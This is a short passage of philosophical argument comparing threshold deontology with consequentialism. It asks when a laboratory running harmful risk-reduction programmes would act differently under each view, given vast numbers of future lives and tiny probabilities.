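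If future people count, so that 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, threshold deontology and consequentialism still differ, but only about programmes that lower the risk by between 1 in 10 trillion and 1 in 10 billion. No real laboratory could tell whether its work fell within that range, so in practice it would make the same choice under either view. The threshold view therefore collapses into consequentialism in practice if it counts future people and tiny probabilities in full, but not if it counts only the living and requires a large benefit for each victim.

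Even when a consequentialist and a threshold deontologist both allow a programme, they may disagree about whether the laboratory has to run it and how far to take it. If each further trial achieved less than the one before, the consequentialist would continue until harming one more victim saved no more than one more life, while the threshold deontologist would stop once it saved fewer than a thousand.
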